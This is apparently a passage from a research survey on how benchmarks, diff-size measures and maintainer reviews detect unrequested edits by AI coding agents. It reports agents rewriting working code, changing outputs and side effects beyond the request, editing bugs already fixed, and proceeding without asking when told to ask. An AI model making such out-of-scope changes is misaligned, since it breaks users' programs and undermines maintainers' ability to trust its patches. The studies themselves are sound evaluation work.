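In one task, the benchmark replaced the body of `handle_mail_rule` with `return 0`. This function processes the messages in a mailbox for paperless-ngx, a program for managing documents. GPT-5.4 had tested the function on a mailbox of messages that the program had already seen. Its assertions required the function to return 0, make no further calls and leave two messages in the mailbox, and a function that does nothing also meets these requirements. The reference tests used messages that the function had to mark as read, delete or move, so they failed immediately.

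GPT-5.4's test could still help catch unrequested edits. It would fail if another agent's edit made the function delete messages it had already seen, which the reference tests might miss. It can catch this added behavior because it expects no effect, whereas a test that expects an effect catches lost behavior. A single test could do both by putting seen and unseen messages in the same mailbox, then checking that the function processed the unseen ones and left the seen ones alone.

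## What diff checks and human reviewers find in patches that passed

Many unrequested edits, such as the catalogue agent's unused module or an extra paragraph in a README, have no behavior for a test to check. A person or a program has to find them by reading the patch and judging how much of it belongs. Researchers have made that judgment easier by building tasks for which they know, at least roughly, how much an agent should change.

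### Faults with a known smallest fix

Zhu and colleagues, who reported that GPT-5.4 wrote 60 new lines in response to a one-line error, built 400 tasks that need only very small fixes. They started from correct solutions in BigCodeBench, a collection of short Python problems with tests, and planted one or two faults in each. A fault might change `<` to `<=`, shift the end of a slice by one, or reverse a sort order. They kept a faulty function only if it failed the tests. Undoing the faults repairs the function, so every task has a known fix. About half of these fixes change a single token (one name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none affects more than two lines.

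To score a repair, Zhu and colleagues remove comments and formatting, then count the tokens that the model inserted, deleted or replaced. Dividing by the length of the longer version gives a distance *d* between 0 and 1. For a faulty function *B*, its known fix *G* and the model's repair *M*,

$$\text{excess}(M) = d(M, B) - d(G, B).$$

Suppose the faulty function has 100 tokens and the known fix replaces one of them, a distance of 0.01. A model that makes the same fix and adds 25 tokens of input checks changes 26 of 125 tokens, a distance of 0.21. Its excess over the known fix, about 0.20, is close to the average of 0.195 that Zhu and colleagues found across 50 model settings, counting only repairs that passed the tests.

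| Model (with reasoning) | Tasks passed | Average excess | Average excess when told to keep the original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 0.228 |

GPT-5.5 passed nearly as many tasks as Gemini 3.1 Pro but had about twice the excess. The last column shows the effect of adding a clause that asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. Over all 50 settings, the clause cut the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of tasks passed by 2.3 percentage points, so many of the extra edits weren't needed to pass.

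Some of the extra edits changed what the function does. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs with very high excess. About 64% added broad validation or fallbacks, 63% solved the problem again in a different way, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. In one task, the original function wrote CPU measurements as one record per line. GPT-5.5's repair passed the tests but collected the records and wrote them as a single JSON array, which would probably break any program that reads the file line by line. The 35% figure is the least certain of the three, because five models that labeled a sample of repairs agreed only moderately on that category.

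*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants faults, but it scores precision, roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex each passed the tests on about 76% of its tasks with single-line faults. The prompt told both to make minimal edits, but their precision was 72% and 40%, respectively. The agent Claude Code reached only 50% precision even when it could run the tests and read the results. A passing test gives an agent no reason to remove unneeded edits.

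The known fix isn't always the only good one or the smallest. In a later experiment with small models that Zhu and colleagues trained, 8.5% of the correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the known fix. The functions in these tasks are also short, averaging about 10 lines, so a model has no opportunity to edit a neighboring module.

A small edit can be wrong. One trained model, which had learned to copy minimal repairs, passed the tests on only 46% of tasks with unfamiliar kinds of fault. Its passing repairs on those tasks were on average slightly smaller than the known fixes, and a score based on edit size alone would have ranked it above every other model in the comparison.

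### Tasks that need no change

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, which tests whether agents leave code alone when the bug is already fixed. In each of its 200 tasks, taken from SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives the original issue and code that already includes the developer's fix. Agents could edit tests, comments and documentation without penalty, but any change to executable code counted as undesirable. The five models tested made such changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

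SWE-bench's task tests would accept many of these changes. The agent starts from the code *C* ∘ *d*, which already includes the developer's patch. By definition, every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes on that code, so an agent that submits nothing resolves the task. The fail-to-pass tests serve only as extra regression tests here, and an unneeded edit fails only if it breaks something that a listed test checks.

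Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed code in 70 of the 200 tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify each run. In 47% of the 70 runs, it found an edit that did not change the program's behavior, which no test of behavior can reject. In 87%, it found that the agent had fixed a similar problem that the issue didn't describe. The 47% figure is probably too high, because GPT-5.4 applied that label more often than human annotators did. For the already-fixed tasks, the researchers report only the resolve rates from the ordinary versions, so the exact share of unneeded edits that the task tests would accept is unknown.

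In about a quarter of the 70 runs, the agent had recognized that the bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway. Adding a correct test file for the fix to the repository helped only a little. Sonnet 4.6 still changed code in 27% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 30%. The wording of the instructions mattered more:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 changed code | GPT-5.4 mini changed code |
|---|---|---|
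| The issue alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, and change nothing if it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

The instruction in the bottom row has a drawback that only the task tests detect. Gloaguen and colleagues also prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already applied a faulty fix, so the code still needed work. With that instruction, GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 94% of these tasks and resolved only 3%. A check that rewards empty patches would have given the model a high score even though it left nearly all the bugs unfixed.

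FixedBench also assumes that the developer's fix is complete. If an agent started from the developer's faulty patch for sympy-23262 and corrected its output for empty tuples, the change would be useful, but FixedBench would count it as undesirable.

### Comparing a patch's size with the developer's

Ordinary tasks need a change, and nobody knows the smallest one. The usual substitute is the reference patch. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, count the files, lines and functions that each patch changes and compute

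$$\rho_m = \log_{10} \frac{m(a)}{m(d)},$$

where *m* is one of the three counts, *a* the agent's patch and *d* the developer's. Zero means that the counts are equal, and 0.30 means that the agent's count is about twice the developer's. If the catalogue's developer changed 10 lines in one file, the agent's 40 lines in four files score 0.60 on both measures.

Shayanfar and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6's patches with the developers' reference patches on 1,083 tasks that the model had resolved in five benchmarks. The model's patches were larger on FeatBench, where agents add features by modifying existing functions, and smaller on FeatureBench, where agents restore code that the benchmark's builders removed. On the other three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the typical patch was about the same size as the reference. FeatBench gives agents no hints about the implementation, which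 may lead to broader changes. On FeatureBench, comments and documentation strings make up a third of the reference lines, and an agent can usually omit them and still pass.

The same agent can therefore look wasteful on one benchmark and restrained on another. Shayanfar and colleagues compare patches with the reference but set no threshold for rejecting them. They recommend finding out what is normal for a particular agent and kind of work, then inspecting the exceptions.

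Other agents write much larger patches. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified, the median system's successful patches contained 122% more changes than the developers', a ratio of 2.22. Goel and colleagues found a similar ratio for changed lines, 2.33, but it fell to 1.09 when they left out test files.

#### Why size is a poor proxy for scope

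A patch can be the right size and still include an unrequested edit. If an agent adds the line that sorts search results by title to a 10-line fix, it changes 11 lines where the developer changed 10, in the same file and function. All three measures are at or near zero, but users now see their results in a different order, and a test that checks the order would fail.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count necessary edits as excess. If a patch changes a function's arguments and therefore has to update 20 callers, those updates look like a large excess when compared with a developer's patch that left the arguments unchanged.

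Luo and colleagues' attempts to shrink patches also show that small size and correctness are different goals. They tried prompts that ask for smaller patches, tools that separate mixed changes, and models trained to make minimal edits. These methods reduced patch size, but they also reduced the number of resolved tasks by between 49 and 217. They then trained a model called RECAP to rewrite finished patches. It brought the average size from 242% above the developer's to 4% above, without reducing the number of resolved tasks. Much of the excess was therefore unnecessary for passing the tests. The resolve rate can't show whether RECAP also removed useful behavior that the tests don't check.

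### What maintainers reject

A maintainer can judge a patch against the request and the project's usual practices, without assuming that a patch should be a particular size. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main results cover only patches that had passed the task tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told who or what had written it.

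The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rates on average. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

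The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection:

- *core functionality*: the patch doesn't correctly resolve the issue, or has bugs
- *breaks other code*: the patch touches unrelated code and causes breakage
- *code quality*: the code is verbose or doesn't follow the project's standards, for example

The only rejection category close to a complaint about scope is "breaks other code", and it applies only when an edit causes damage. A harmless but unwanted edit has no category of its own, so a maintainer who objected to one would probably choose "code quality", which also covers badly written fixes. METR's figure of one half includes rejections of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many patches contained unrequested edits.

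The review also left out some of those edits, because METR removed leftover debugging files beforehand and told the maintainers to ignore the project's testing requirements. This made the review fairer to agents that had no instructions about either, but it excluded two things a maintainer might want an agent to clean up. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback.

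Quality complaints also dominated METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and much smaller review. METR staff read 15 pull requests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four of which had passed the developers' tests, and found none ready to merge. They faulted the agent for doing too little in the four that passed, all of which had inadequate tests of their own and three of which had poor documentation.

One of the agent's solutions in that review does contain extra type checks. The task was to write a JavaScript function that extracts part of a string without splitting an emoji. The agent's function has three checks that each raise an error if an argument has the wrong type, and the human developer's has none. None of the human-written tests passes an argument of the wrong type, so they can't detect the checks, but a reviewer would see them in the function's opening lines.

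#### Scope complaints in ordinary projects

Maintainers of open-source projects seldom give scope as their reason for rejecting an agent's pull request. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reviews 600 rejected pull requests from agents and puts 24 (4%) in a category for unwanted features, which includes excessive or unnecessary changes, and 133 (22%) in a category for problems with the code itself. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports a figure of 1.5% for pull requests too large to review properly. These shares probably understate how often maintainers object to extra changes, because a maintainer can ask the contributor to remove them and then merge the rest.

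A benchmark can turn some of these objections into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) takes requirements that maintainers raised during code review, such as compatibility with existing uses, and tests them separately from the requested change. Many repairs that pass the functional tests violate these requirements. The added tests make part of a maintainer's judgment repeatable, but they can't cover objections that nobody has raised yet or that a program can't check.

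Reviewers also miss faults that tests would catch, as the scipy maintainers did with `differential_entropy`. METR's maintainers couldn't run tests during their review, so their verdicts depended heavily on reading the code.

### Requests that leave the scope open

Sometimes even a careful reader of the diff can't tell whether an edit was in scope, because the request doesn't say. A small experiment varied the request for an invented program in which a queue for returned goods and a queue for a warehouse use the same function to interpret priorities. The ticket asks for a new "expedite" priority. One version limits it to returns, so the agent should change only the returns code. The other applies it everywhere, so the agent should change the shared function. The agents chose the right place in all 18 runs across the two versions.

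Another version didn't specify which queues should accept the new priority, and nothing in the repository settled it. Agents had instructions to ask for clarification if an ambiguity prevented them from justifying an implementation. The agent asked and stopped in five of nine runs and changed the code without asking in the other four. Two of those patches affected only returns and two changed the shared function, but all four passed every test suite, including the full one.

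The experiment used a single scenario, and nine runs are too few to compare agents. But it shows a problem that more tests of existing behavior wouldn't solve. The suites could check that the old priorities still worked, but not where the new priority belonged, because nobody had decided that. A size check wouldn't have helped either, since both possible changes take only a few lines.
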